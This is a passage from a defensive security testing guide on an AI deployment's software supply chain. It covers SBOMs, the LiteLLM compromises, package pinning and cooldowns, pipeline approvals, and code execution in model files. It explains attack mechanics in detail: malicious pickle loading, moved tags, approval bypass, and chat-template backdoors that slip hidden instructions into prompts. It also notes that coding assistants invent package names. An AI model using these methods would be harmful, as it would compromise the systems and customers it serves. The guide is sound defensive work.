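The general baseline is the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organizations published in July 2026. It has 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component. New fields include a hash of the component and the "generation context", which is whether the SBOM was produced before, during or after the build. SBOM producers should include transitive dependencies at any depth and mark missing information as unknown or withheld. They can list copied code as if it were a separate dependency.

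CISA wants readers to be able to rule out a new flaw if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. The tool tests show that this conclusion is often unsafe today. CISA's document doesn't cover methods for checking completeness, though it suggests binary analysis as one way to detect unlisted components. The tools also omit some fields. In Prado and colleagues' tests, only cdxgen recorded hashes or the generation context, and none of the three tools named a component's supplier.

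In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which adds fields for AI systems to the general ones. It is voluntary, and CISA refers readers to the copy on the website of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. Ordinary SBOMs often omit datasets and training settings, as *AIGen* (2026) notes. The G7 fields fall into seven clusters:

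- Metadata: who produced the SBOM, when and with which tool.
- System-level properties: the system's components, its data flow and its intended use.
- Models: each model's identity, hash, lineage, training and license.
- Datasets: their origin, content, sensitivity and license.
- Infrastructure: the software and hardware needed to run the system.
- Security properties: protective measures, certifications and links to known flaws.
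- Key performance indicators: security measurements and figures such as uptime.

Testers need only some of these. A short entry for the retailer's assistant, with invented names, might read:

| Field | Entry | What the testers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | example-chat-12b, revision 4 | Confirm which copy the server loads |
| Model hash | SHA-256 values for three weight files, the tokenizer, the configuration and the chat template | Recompute them from the files on the GPU machine |
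| Lineage, within the model description | An outside developer adapted it from example-base-12b; another account compressed it | List everyone who could have altered the weights |
| System data flow | Chat page → agent framework → gateway → own inference server or provider A or B; framework → document store and three tool servers | Compare each arrow with the recorded connections |
| External interfaces, within the data flow | Provider A, provider B, helpdesk vendor | Look for outgoing connections that are not on the list |
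| Infrastructure software | Versions of the inference server, GPU driver and container software | Check for known flaws |
| Dataset provenance | Unknown for the base model | Record the gap |

For the hash field, the G7 text gives "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts" as examples of what to hash, so a supplier could reasonably hash the weights alone. Someone could then replace the chat template and the hash would still match. The testers should therefore hash every file in the model's folder. To verify the stated lineage, they need to separately check signatures and the model itself.

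The G7 group considered a field for how much a system may decide on its own but left it out. The retailer should add one anyway, because the refund server, unlike the order-lookup server, can pay out money.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, show how little of this information a tool can collect automatically. They ran OWASP's AI bill of materials generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Completeness scores averaged 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. The generator found a license for 73% of the models, training or reference datasets for 39%, and a meaningful description for only 211 models.

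Model publishers may not be entirely to blame for the empty fields. Some fields, including intended use, were empty for every model, which suggests that the generator doesn't fill them. The score also counts filled fields without checking whether they are correct. It applies to one model at a time, so a model with a perfect score could still be part of a deployment with unlisted tool servers.

### Estimating what both lists missed

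Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works on inventories. Suppose one SBOM tool lists 400 components in the retailer's images, another lists 300, and 240 are in both lists. The second tool found 240 of the first tool's 400, or 60%. If it found 60% of all components, its 300 are 60% of the total:

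400 × 300 / 240 = 500

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different components. The estimated total is about 500, so about 40 appear in neither list. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total is roughly 480 to 520, which means 20 to 60 components are missing from both lists.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a component's presence in one doesn't make it more or less likely to be in the other. SBOM tools usually violate this assumption because they read the same package records and so tend to find the same components. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the images also contain 100 pieces of copied code that neither tool can detect. The true total is then 600, and 140 components are missing from both lists, but the formula still gives 500 because the lists haven't changed.

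Some mistakes make the estimate too high instead. If 20 of the 240 shared components have different names in the two lists, the testers count an overlap of only 220 and get a total of 545. The estimate also rises if one tool includes development packages and the other leaves them out. The testers should match names and apply the same scope to both lists before calculating. After that, the main worry is components that both tools tend to miss, so it is safer to report "probably more than 40" than "40".

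The formula doesn't show what kind of component is missing. To find out, the testers can plant known components, using Reichmann and colleagues' method. Before the retailer's engineers update their inventory, a tester hides ten of these canaries in staging: three copied source files, three ordinary packages, two files that a program downloads at startup, and two sidecars. If the engineers find everything except the copied files, the retailer knows which gap to close first.

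### Timing a search

In the final check, the testers name one component and time how long the deployment's owner takes to find every place it runs. They choose something obscure, such as the small text-parsing package from the earlier example. They already know it runs in the gateway, the document store's import job and one sidecar, but they don't tell the owner how many places there are.

The testers time the search from when they give the owner the package's name and affected versions until the owner says the list is complete. The owner may use any tool or ask any colleague, but must give the version and the evidence for each place on the list. The testers also record the number of places missed, because a ten-minute answer that omits the sidecar is worse than a complete one that takes an hour. This measures only the search, while the response time in a real incident also includes noticing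 the problem and acting on it.

They then repeat the test with a package that the retailer doesn't run. This is often harder, because the owner has to rule out every place it could be. According to Reddypalle and colleagues, after a serious flaw in the web framework React in December 2025, the industry still had no established automated way to confirm or rule out that a project contained a given open-source component. If the owner answers "not in the SBOM", the testers ask which containers, model folders and tool servers the SBOM covers.

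## Testing software packages and the build pipeline

Once the testers know which packages run, they can test how those packages got into the deployment. A Python package starts as source code in a maintainer's repository, usually on GitHub. The maintainer's build pipeline turns the code into a release and uploads it to a registry such as PyPI. The retailer's own pipeline then downloads the release, installs it in a container image and sends the image to the cluster. Other people's code can run at four points in this process.

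| Point | What runs | What it can usually read |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The scripts and third-party tools that the pipeline calls | The pipeline's secrets, sometimes including publishing rights |
| Install | Build scripts, if the package arrives as source code | The build machine's files and credentials |
| Interpreter startup | Certain files in Python's package folder | Whatever the Python program that is starting can read |
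| Import | The package's own code | Whatever the importing program can read |

Code that runs at startup is the easiest to overlook. Whenever Python starts, it processes every ".pth" file in the package folder and runs the lines that begin with "import". A malicious package can therefore run on a machine where no program ever loads it, and a search for programs that import the package will miss this. Even running pip, Python's standard installer, triggers the code, because pip is a Python program. In 2026, attackers used this method in both compromises of LiteLLM, the open-source gateway.

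### March: a stolen publishing token

The March attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline used to check its builds for known flaws. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, intruders had stolen a privileged token from the Trivy project, and its maintainers missed some credentials when they replaced them on March 1. On March 19, a group known as TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made pipeline step, to malicious code. A tag is a label that a project's owner can point at different code at any time. Pipelines that referenced the action by a moved tag ran the attackers' code, which copied their secrets and then let the real scan finish as usual.

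Sources differ on how the altered scanner entered LiteLLM's pipeline. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) attributes it to a "mutable reference" to the action. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* attributes it to a script that installed the newest Trivy on every run, with no fixed version or checksum. In both versions, the pipeline accepted whatever the Trivy project's accounts had most recently published, and the attackers stole LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token.

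The token let the attackers skip LiteLLM's pipeline. According to Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon*, they uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and followed 13 minutes later with version 1.82.8, which added a startup file. A bug made this file launch copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch. The company made the first report to PyPI (FutureSearch, 2026).

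PyPI's *Incident Report* puts the first report of the bad LiteLLM versions at 1 hour 19 minutes after upload. The registry quarantined them, meaning it stopped offering the files, 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. By then they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs were taking the newest version automatically. Mirrors and caches also download packages, so 119,000 isn't the number of victims.

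### October: the genuine pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the second attack, lists the new defenses, including a separate repository for releases, signed container images and trusted publishing. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts uploads from a registered pipeline that authenticates each release with a short-lived token, so there is no long-lived publishing token to steal.

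*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when a configuration file containing the master key to an internal agent platform was added to a public repository. Staff quickly removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On October 10, 136 days later, the attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The platform needed only permission to propose code changes, but the token carried all the owner's rights, and GitHub doesn't require a second authentication factor when someone uses such a token.

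The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the times of the later steps.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 10, 22:11 | The attacker runs jobs in throwaway branches to steal two engineers' tokens, then deletes the run records |
| October 21, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the release repository's protection and points the pipeline at a lookalike source, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI" |
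| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| 11:46 | The container images follow |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | Docker Hub stops offering the bad images |

The attacker first tried to get the change to the release pipeline approved in the ordinary way and failed, because LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the restriction off.

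A release also normally needs approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to ship fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the release and another's to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule, so the relaxation probably wasn't necessary for the attack but made it harder to notice.

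The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the bad version, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials the same day.

### What a valid signature proves

LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the October release. The table shows which controls would have stopped each bad version from reaching users.

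| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing, with no publishing tokens left | Yes, but LiteLLM didn't use it yet | No, the attacker controlled the trusted pipeline |
| Approval by a second person | No, the upload bypassed the pipeline | No, the attacker held two engineers' tokens |
| Valid signature or attestation | Only if users had refused releases without one | No, the genuine pipeline signed the release |
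| User's lock file with hashes | Yes, unless someone updated it during the attack | Yes, with the same exception |
| Three-day wait before installing | Yes | Yes |

An attestation is a signed record of the pipeline that produced a release. A valid attestation is good evidence that the release wasn't uploaded with only a stolen publishing token. It doesn't show that whoever changed the pipeline's instructions had permission, or that the code is safe. The October attacker published malicious code using tokens from three compromised developer accounts, so *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a Mozilla.ai post, goes too far in saying that trusted publishing makes it impossible to publish a malicious package from such an account.

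The retailer can't refuse every package that lacks attestations, because almost nothing would install. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found attestations on the latest release of only 2.0–6.6% of packages in four large registries.

A milder rule rejects a release only if its evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this rule on npm, the JavaScript registry. Only 17.5% of the attacked packages in its census had any earlier evidence to compare with. Even when earlier evidence exists, an attacker who controls the pipeline can supply the usual evidence with a malicious release.

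Comparing the package with its public source works better, though it takes more effort. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the October release's build settings had an added line, found in no public commit, that copied a folder of malicious files into the package. Four other files also differed from the source, but they had the same harmless edit in earlier, clean releases, so an alarm for any difference would have gone off for those releases too.

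### The odds of installing a bad release

Suppose one of the retailer's build jobs installs the newest LiteLLM once a day, at a random time. On a day like March 24, the bad versions are available for 152 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the chance that the job installs one is

152 / 1,440 ≈ 0.106, or about 11%.

If 50 such jobs run at independent times, the chance that at least one installs a bad version is

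1 − (1 − 0.106)^50 ≈ 0.996.

On average, about five of them would. October's window on PyPI was shorter, at about 103 minutes, but the same sum still gives 98%.

Real jobs often share a schedule. If all 50 start at 2 a.m., they all hit the window or all miss it, so the chance of any hit falls back to about 11%.

A cooldown makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, regardless of the number of jobs, because PyPI removed the bad versions well within that time. The Python installer uv already had such a setting in March, and pip gained one in version 26.1, as InfoQ (2026) reports. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates automatically, now waits three days by default, according to SecurityWeek.

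Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 past incidents and found that a strict one-day wait before installing new releases would alone have kept out 36 of them. Testers should check that the retailer's setting is strict. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has a one-day wait by default, but it will still install a younger release if no older one fits the request.

Cooldowns depend on somebody finding the malware during the wait. LWN quotes a critic, Paterson, who says they can't work as "a sensible or moral system" for everyone and would rather have registries hold back new releases themselves. The LiteLLM cases give this objection some support. A security researcher reported the October release, but the March malware came to light because a bug in the attackers' code crashed a user's machine. Without that bug, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

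The main drawback of waiting before installing new releases is that security fixes also arrive late. PyPI's solution is to combine the wait with vulnerability scanning and let urgent fixes through. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default, and developers using pip or uv can set it to zero for a single installation.

*dependency cooldown considered harmful* argues against delaying dependency updates. In its simulation, an eight-day wait is worthwhile only if an attack does about 12,000 times as much harm as a known flaw left unpatched, although waiting is the better choice for services such as payments. The calculation assumes that the wait delays every fix, so it applies less to a policy that exempts fixes.

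Three days is also short compared with the time most projects take. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found a median delay of 73.2 days in Java projects that used Dependabot's security updates. But even a short delay matters for the most severe flaws, because attackers can learn from a public patch what to exploit. For that reason, LiteLLM now distributes its most severe fixes privately before publishing them.

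The retailer should therefore keep the three-day wait and practice making exceptions for urgent fixes. Testers can release a harmless mock fix in staging and time how long it takes to reach the gateway. Each exception should cover a single version, since a permanent exception for LiteLLM would also let in the next malicious release.

### Testing what the build installs

The team has three tester-days for packages and the pipeline. It first sets up two private registries in staging, one for the retailer's own packages and one that stands in for PyPI. The canary package leaves a different marker at build, install, startup and import, so the log shows which stages it reached. Before each test, the team deliberately installs the canary to confirm that the markers arrive, because missing markers from a broken canary could be mistaken for a strong defense.

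| Test | Passes if | Common false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned versions | Every job ignores a newer canary version | The application has fixed versions, but a helper script fetches the newest ones when it runs |
| Lock files with hashes | The build stops when a file changes but its version number doesn't | The build machine used a cached copy and never downloaded the altered file |
| Private names | The build takes the private package even when the public one has a higher version | Build machines are safe, but developers' laptops have different settings |
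| Invented names | The installer refuses any name that isn't on an approved list | The installation failed only because nobody has registered the name yet |
| Mutable tags | The pipeline still runs the old code after the testers move a tag | The pinned pipeline step downloads the newest version of a tool |

**Unpinned versions.** This test shows whether a new release can enter a build or installation without anyone choosing it. The testers take a package that the retailer uses, add the marker, raise the version number and publish the modified package in the stand-in registry. Then they run every job that installs packages, including image builds and the script that sets up a new developer's laptop. To test the waiting period, they publish two marked releases, one dated an hour ago and the other four days ago. A job that takes the newest version should skip the hour-old release and accept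 the four-day-old one.

Testers also restart the tool servers, because some scripts fetch their dependencies each time they run. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security company SafeDep exploited this. A reviewer approves a harmless script that names a package without specifying a version. The attacker publishes a malicious version of the package only after the review, so the reviewer could not have caught it.

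A lock file needs hashes because a version number alone doesn't fix a package's contents. Until July 2026, anyone with a project's PyPI publishing token could add a new file to a years-old release, and an installer might have chosen that file. PyPI's maintainers know of no such attack, and the index now rejects new files once a release is 14 days old. Hashes also protect releases younger than that.

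The testers put a marked file in the stand-in registry under the version number the retailer already uses, clear the caches and run the build. If the retailer's "lock file" came from `pip freeze`, the build will probably accept the marked file, because that command records versions but no hashes.

The testers also need to find out who or what updates the lock file. A program that updated it at noon UTC on March 24 could have recorded the malicious file's hash, and every later build that could still get a copy of that file would then have passed the hash check.

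Suppose the retailer keeps its refund code in a private package called "shop-refund-tools". If pip is configured with both the private registry and the public one, PyPI, it gives neither priority and normally installs the highest version. An attacker could then get code onto the retailer's build machines by publishing a package with the same name on PyPI as version 99. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) traces this attack, called dependency confusion, to a 2021 disclosure by the researcher Birsan.

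Signatures don't solve the problem because most signing systems prove who built a package but not which registry delivered it, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out. The testers copy each private name into the stand-in public registry with a higher version number and run the builds, once with the lock file and once without it, as when a developer adds a new package. They also look up the names on the real PyPI, without registering anything. If a stranger already owns one, the team phones the retailer's contact.

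Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register those names. Churilov gave five models nearly 40,000 programming prompts each and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so one malicious package could reach users of several assistants.

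The risk for any single name is small, since outsiders registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. The models date from October 2025 to March 2026, so the retailer should measure the assistant it uses now. The rate of invented names also depends on the prompt. For coding models that run on a user's own machine, *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports rates of 0–10% for routine tasks and 40–73% for prompts designed to draw out false names.

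The testers give the assistant 100 tasks typical of the retailer's work and look up every package it names, without installing any. Some names that look invented are correct, because a package's import name can differ from its registry name. Programs import "cv2", for example, from a package called "opencv-python". The testers then create canaries in the stand-in registry under a few of the invented names and have the assistant repeat the tasks in staging, with permission to install. Checking that a package name exists won't prevent this attack, because the attacker will have registered it.

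**Mutable tags.** The testers copy the third-party pipeline steps and base images into the retailer's staging area, move a tag to a marked version, and run the pipeline to see whether it uses that version. PyPI recommends referring to pipeline steps by commit identifier, which always points to the same code. The equivalent for images is the digest. Testers should also check what each step downloads. If JFrog's account of the March incident is right, pinning the Trivy action would not have helped, because LiteLLM's script fetched the newest version of the scanner.

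Container images need their own test even if every Python package has a fixed version. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October, LiteLLM's Docker tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" delivered the compromised build until 14:20, almost an hour after PyPI had quarantined the package.

### Testing who can change the pipeline

The retailer's own pipeline has the same weak points as LiteLLM's. Anyone who controls the retailer's pipeline can put any program into the gateway's container, which also holds the keys for both model providers. The testers work on a staging copy of the retailer's GitHub organization, with test accounts and canary credentials.

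| Test | Passes if | Common false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Token scope and lifetime | An unreviewed job can't read publishing credentials, and a copied job token soon stops working | The pipeline's tokens are narrow, but a connected tool holds an administrator's token |
| Self-approval | No single identity can release anything, even by changing the rules first | The rule stopped the testers, but they never tried to switch it off |
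| Revocation | Every service refuses the leaked key | Staff deleted the file and closed the ticket |

**Token scope and lifetime.** The testers use an ordinary developer's account to create a throwaway branch, as the October attacker did, and run a job that lists the names, but not the values, of the secrets it can read. The job then tries to publish a canary with any publishing credential it finds. The testers also copy the job's own temporary token to another machine and try it an hour after the job ends.

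Next, the testers list every tool with access to the code, including coding agents, chat assistants and scanners, and check whose token each one uses. An agent that proposes changes to one repository needs an account that can do only that. Two-factor authentication on the owner's account does not replace the need for a token with limited permissions, as the October attack showed.

**Self-approval.** PyPI advises maintainers to require a review before each publication. The testers try to defeat the retailer's version of this rule in three rounds:

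- With one engineer's account, they start a release and try to approve it.
- With an owner's account, they try to switch off the approval rule or redirect the pipeline to a different source, and then release.
- With two engineers' accounts, they start the release from one and approve it from the other.

The two-engineer round will usually succeed, because the rule requires separate accounts rather than separate people. It is useful for showing whether an intruder could get both engineers' tokens from one place. In October, the owner's token gave access to both.

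If the owner's round succeeds, the retailer needs a control that its GitHub owner can't change. For example, the cluster could reject any gateway image that isn't signed with a hardware key, and somebody with no rights over the repositories could control both the key and the cluster's rules.

The team should also ask for a list of the approval rules the retailer has temporarily relaxed and when each exception ends. Finally, the testers delete the record of their own release and check whether a copy survives elsewhere. In October, the attacker deleted the release records 14 minutes after publishing.

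**Revocation.** The testers put three canary keys in one configuration file, commit it to a private test repository and report the leak through the retailer's normal channel. They use three keys because staff may replace most of a batch and miss one, as happened at both Trivy and LiteLLM. An hour later and again the next day, they try each key against every service that accepted it before. For each key, they record the time from the report to the first refusal.

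They can then check whether previously leaked keys still work. The retailer lists every key that its staff reported as exposed in the past year, and each key's owner tries the old value once, with written permission. Any key that still works is a serious finding, even if nobody has misused it yet.

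## Testing model files for code that runs when they are loaded

Lock files and waiting periods don't protect the retailer from a bad model, because the model comes from a model hub instead of a package registry. Most of the download is weights, which are numbers, but some model formats also contain instructions, and the folder around the weights may hold Python files, settings and templates that a program will run. The team has two tester-days to find out which of these can run code on the retailer's machines. Checking whether somebody has altered the weights requires other tests.

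### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file, and PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, relies on it by default. A pickle file contains a list of small instructions for rebuilding the saved object. A simple interpreter inside Python carries them out in order:

1. An import instruction names a function, and Python fetches it from the installed libraries.
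2. Other instructions put the function's arguments, such as the name of a weights file, on a stack of intermediate values.
3. An invoke instruction calls the function with those arguments.
4. The result goes back on the stack, where later instructions can change it or build it into something larger.
5. At the stop instruction, whatever lies on top of the stack is the loaded model.

Whoever writes the file chooses the function in the first step. In a legitimate file, this function rebuilds a table of weights, but an attacker can choose one that runs an operating-system command. The command runs with all the permissions of the loading program, before that program has a model to inspect. The rest of the file can be a working model, so the retailer might notice nothing afterward. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face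 that stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Some inference servers also unpickle messages that arrive over the network, which creates the same danger without any model file.

### Restricted loading and safetensors

PyTorch has a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, in which the interpreter can call only a short list of functions for rebuilding weights and a few simple types. It can't import anything else. This mode has been the default since version 2.6. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* warns that a hostile file can still crash or stall the program in this mode, and that memory corruption might still be possible.

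Restricted mode also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one file that the mode would refuse. The error message includes instructions for switching the restriction off, with a warning to do so only for a trusted source. Some libraries switch it off automatically. The language-processing library flair does this inside its own loading function, so a developer who relies on PyTorch's default doesn't get it.

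Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that tailors the list of permitted functions to the model. It analyzes the source code of the library that produced the model to work out which functions such a model needs, and blocks the rest. In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, it blocked every malicious one and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's restricted mode. The results varied a lot by library. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library. An attacker might still combine permitted functions into something harmful, although nobody had observed such an attack when the paper appeared.

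A safetensors file contains no instructions to run. It holds weight values and a description of how to arrange them, and it has no way to specify a function. Independent auditors have reviewed the format. Its drawback is that the program must get the model's structure from somewhere else. The inference server already has the code for common designs, but the code for an unusual one may come from the same stranger who uploaded the weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that the risk has then just moved from the weights file to the model's code.

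Makers of large language models now mostly publish in safetensors or GGUF, a format designed for fast loading, but pickle is still in use. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later study counted only new repositories, so its lower figure doesn't mean that the old files are gone. Adapted copies are a particular worry for the retailer because its model passed through two other accounts after the original developer released it. Kellas and colleagues found that some adapted versions of well-known safetensors models came with an extra pickle file holding the training settings.

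### Other parts of the download that can run

Some models need Python code that the loading library doesn't have, so their publishers put it in the repository. The `trust_remote_code` setting in Hugging Face's Transformers library and the `trust_repo` setting in PyTorch Hub control whether that code runs. Turning either on lets the repository run any Python code on the host machine during loading, as *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) explains. Storing the weights in Safetensors format doesn't prevent this, because the code is in a separate file. The publisher can change that file after the retailer has reviewed it, unless the download is tied to one commit.

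A configuration file contains only names and numbers, but it can still cause code to run if the loader acts on the names. Keras, another model-building library, describes a model's layers in such a file. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras would accept an ordinary Python function in place of a layer and call it during loading, even in "safe mode". This was one of six previously unknown flaws they found in Keras and Skops, a format for simpler statistical models. Each allowed an attacker to run code. Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when it loaded files in an older format. Keras had fixed its three flaws by version 3.11.3, but Google's security team still told the researchers, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection."

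The chat template, which formats every conversation for the model, is a small program with conditions and loops. A GGUF file stores the template as text next to the weights. Servers load it automatically, and anyone with standard file-editing tools can change it, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes. An attacker could add a condition that inserts a hidden instruction into the prompt whenever a customer mentions a certain product. The altered template would open no files and start no programs, so monitoring for those actions would miss it, but it could alter answers to customers, one of the retailer's two harmful outcomes. If the server doesn't restrict what templates can call, a template may also call Python functions and run commands.

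Testers can easily forget format converters. A converter that turns a pickle file into safetensors has to read the pickle first, and if it does so without restrictions, any malicious code in the file runs on the conversion machine. The converted file is clean, so a scan of it finds nothing. Other helper programs carry the same risk. Digregorio and colleagues found that the Skops tool for writing a model's documentation page could silently fall back to a pickle-based loader.

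Finally, the program that reads a file may have a bug. A GGUF file begins with counts of the weight tables and settings that follow. If the parser doesn't check these counts against the actual file, a false one may make it read or write outside its own memory, which attackers can sometimes use to run code. ONNX, a format that many libraries share, limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations, so Digregorio and colleagues consider code execution through it unlikely. However, outside libraries can add operations, and those libraries can have bugs like any other software.

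### When a scanner gives no answer

A model scanner reads a file without loading it and looks for instructions that could do harm. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three open-source scanners on 170 pickle and PyTorch files they had built. Some files were renamed copies of others, so the researchers grouped them into 145 families and counted each family once. They labeled 70 families malicious and 65 benign, and left 10 unlabeled because their files were deliberately broken.

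The researchers, who work at eBay, separately scored whether a scanner's verdicts were right and how often it reached a verdict.

| Scanner | Malicious, flagged | Malicious, no verdict | Benign, cleared | Benign, flagged | Benign, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 45 | 0 | 20 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 15 |

ModelScan classified only 67 of the 135 labeled families. It classified all 67 correctly, so its F1 score on them, a common measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, was 100%. Its scans of the other 68 started but didn't finish, and 48 of those families were malicious. An intake check that treats "no finding" as a pass would therefore have admitted 48 of the 70 malicious families, or 69%.

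ModelAudit classified every labeled family and flagged all the malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones (92%). That rate overstates the false alarms a company would see in daily use. The benign families it flagged use custom serialization, which rebuilds objects by calling special functions, much as an attack does. ModelAudit warns that a file could run code, but the benchmark counts the warning as wrong if the file does nothing malicious. Many everyday downloads contain little more than tables of weights, so a scanner has much less to flag. The malicious files were synthetic, so the perfect detection rate may not carry over to real attacks.

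Rejecting a file if any of the three scanners flagged it gave the same result as using ModelAudit alone, with 70 detections and 60 false alarms. The published counts suggest that it would be better to accept ModelScan's verdict where it gives one and use ModelAudit for the rest. On these files, that would have caught all 70 malicious families with only 20 false alarms. But this rule would miss any malicious file that ModelScan clears, and ModelScan has cleared some in other collections, including nine of the 84 malicious models in the PickleBall test.

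### How scanners do on real models

Qin and colleagues tested scanners on 959 published benign models and 92 malicious models, some of them real and others built to represent known attacks. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner finished scanning.

| Scanner | Files finished | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
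| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Fickling flagged nearly everything in this test too, so unusual files don't fully explain its false alarms in the eBay test. Its default list permits only a few built-in functions, and almost every real model needs others. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed no malicious models but flagged more than a quarter of the benign ones. ModelAudit wasn't tested here, and its false-alarm rate in everyday use is unknown.

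DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, uses the normal loading library to find the pickle instructions in a file, records what they would do without carrying out the dangerous ones, and gives the relevant steps to a language model to assess. This helps with functions that have both good and bad uses. For example, attackers can use Python's `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, but YOLO models also use it in normal loading, and the three older scanners flag them for it.

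DITTO's results depend on which language model does the judging. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. Qin and colleagues also assembled the benchmark themselves, so one built by someone else would be a harder test.

An attacker who knows how a static scanner works can build a malicious file that the scanner doesn't flag, so the retailer needs a loader that rejects dangerous files even when the scan finds nothing.

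### How false alarms swamp the reviewers

The retailer has one model today, and one person can look into every warning about it. Suppose its analysts start experimenting and download 2,000 pickle files a year, of which two are malicious. That is probably too gloomy. Among the files in popular new repositories, Hugging Face had labeled 21 "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues found all 21 to be benign. With PickleScan's rates from the table, the year's false alarms would number

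1,998 × 0.983 × 0.287 ≈ 564.

If PickleScan finishes scanning both malicious files and flags them, two of its 566 alarms are real. Reviewing all the alarms at half an hour each would take 283 hours, or about seven working weeks.

By the same calculation, ModelScan would raise only 78 false alarms, but reviewers would also have to check about 414 files that it would not finish scanning, for a total of 492 files. DITTO would raise about 14 false alarms.

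Someone who has approved 200 harmless files in a row is likely to approve the next one without much thought. The testers can measure this by adding one canary file to a week's alarms and checking whether the reviewer stops it. They should tell the reviewer's manager beforehand, because the purpose is to test the effect of the workload rather than the reviewer.

It is better to reduce the number of files that people must review than to ask reviewers to be more vigilant. The retailer can refuse a pickle file whenever the publisher offers the same model in safetensors. It can open the remaining files in PyTorch's restricted mode and send only the rejected ones to a reviewer. If about 15% fail, as in the sample that Kellas and colleagues took, 2,000 files would produce about 300 reviews even if none were available in safetensors. The restricted mode would already have stopped those 300 files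 from running.

### What developers do with flagged models

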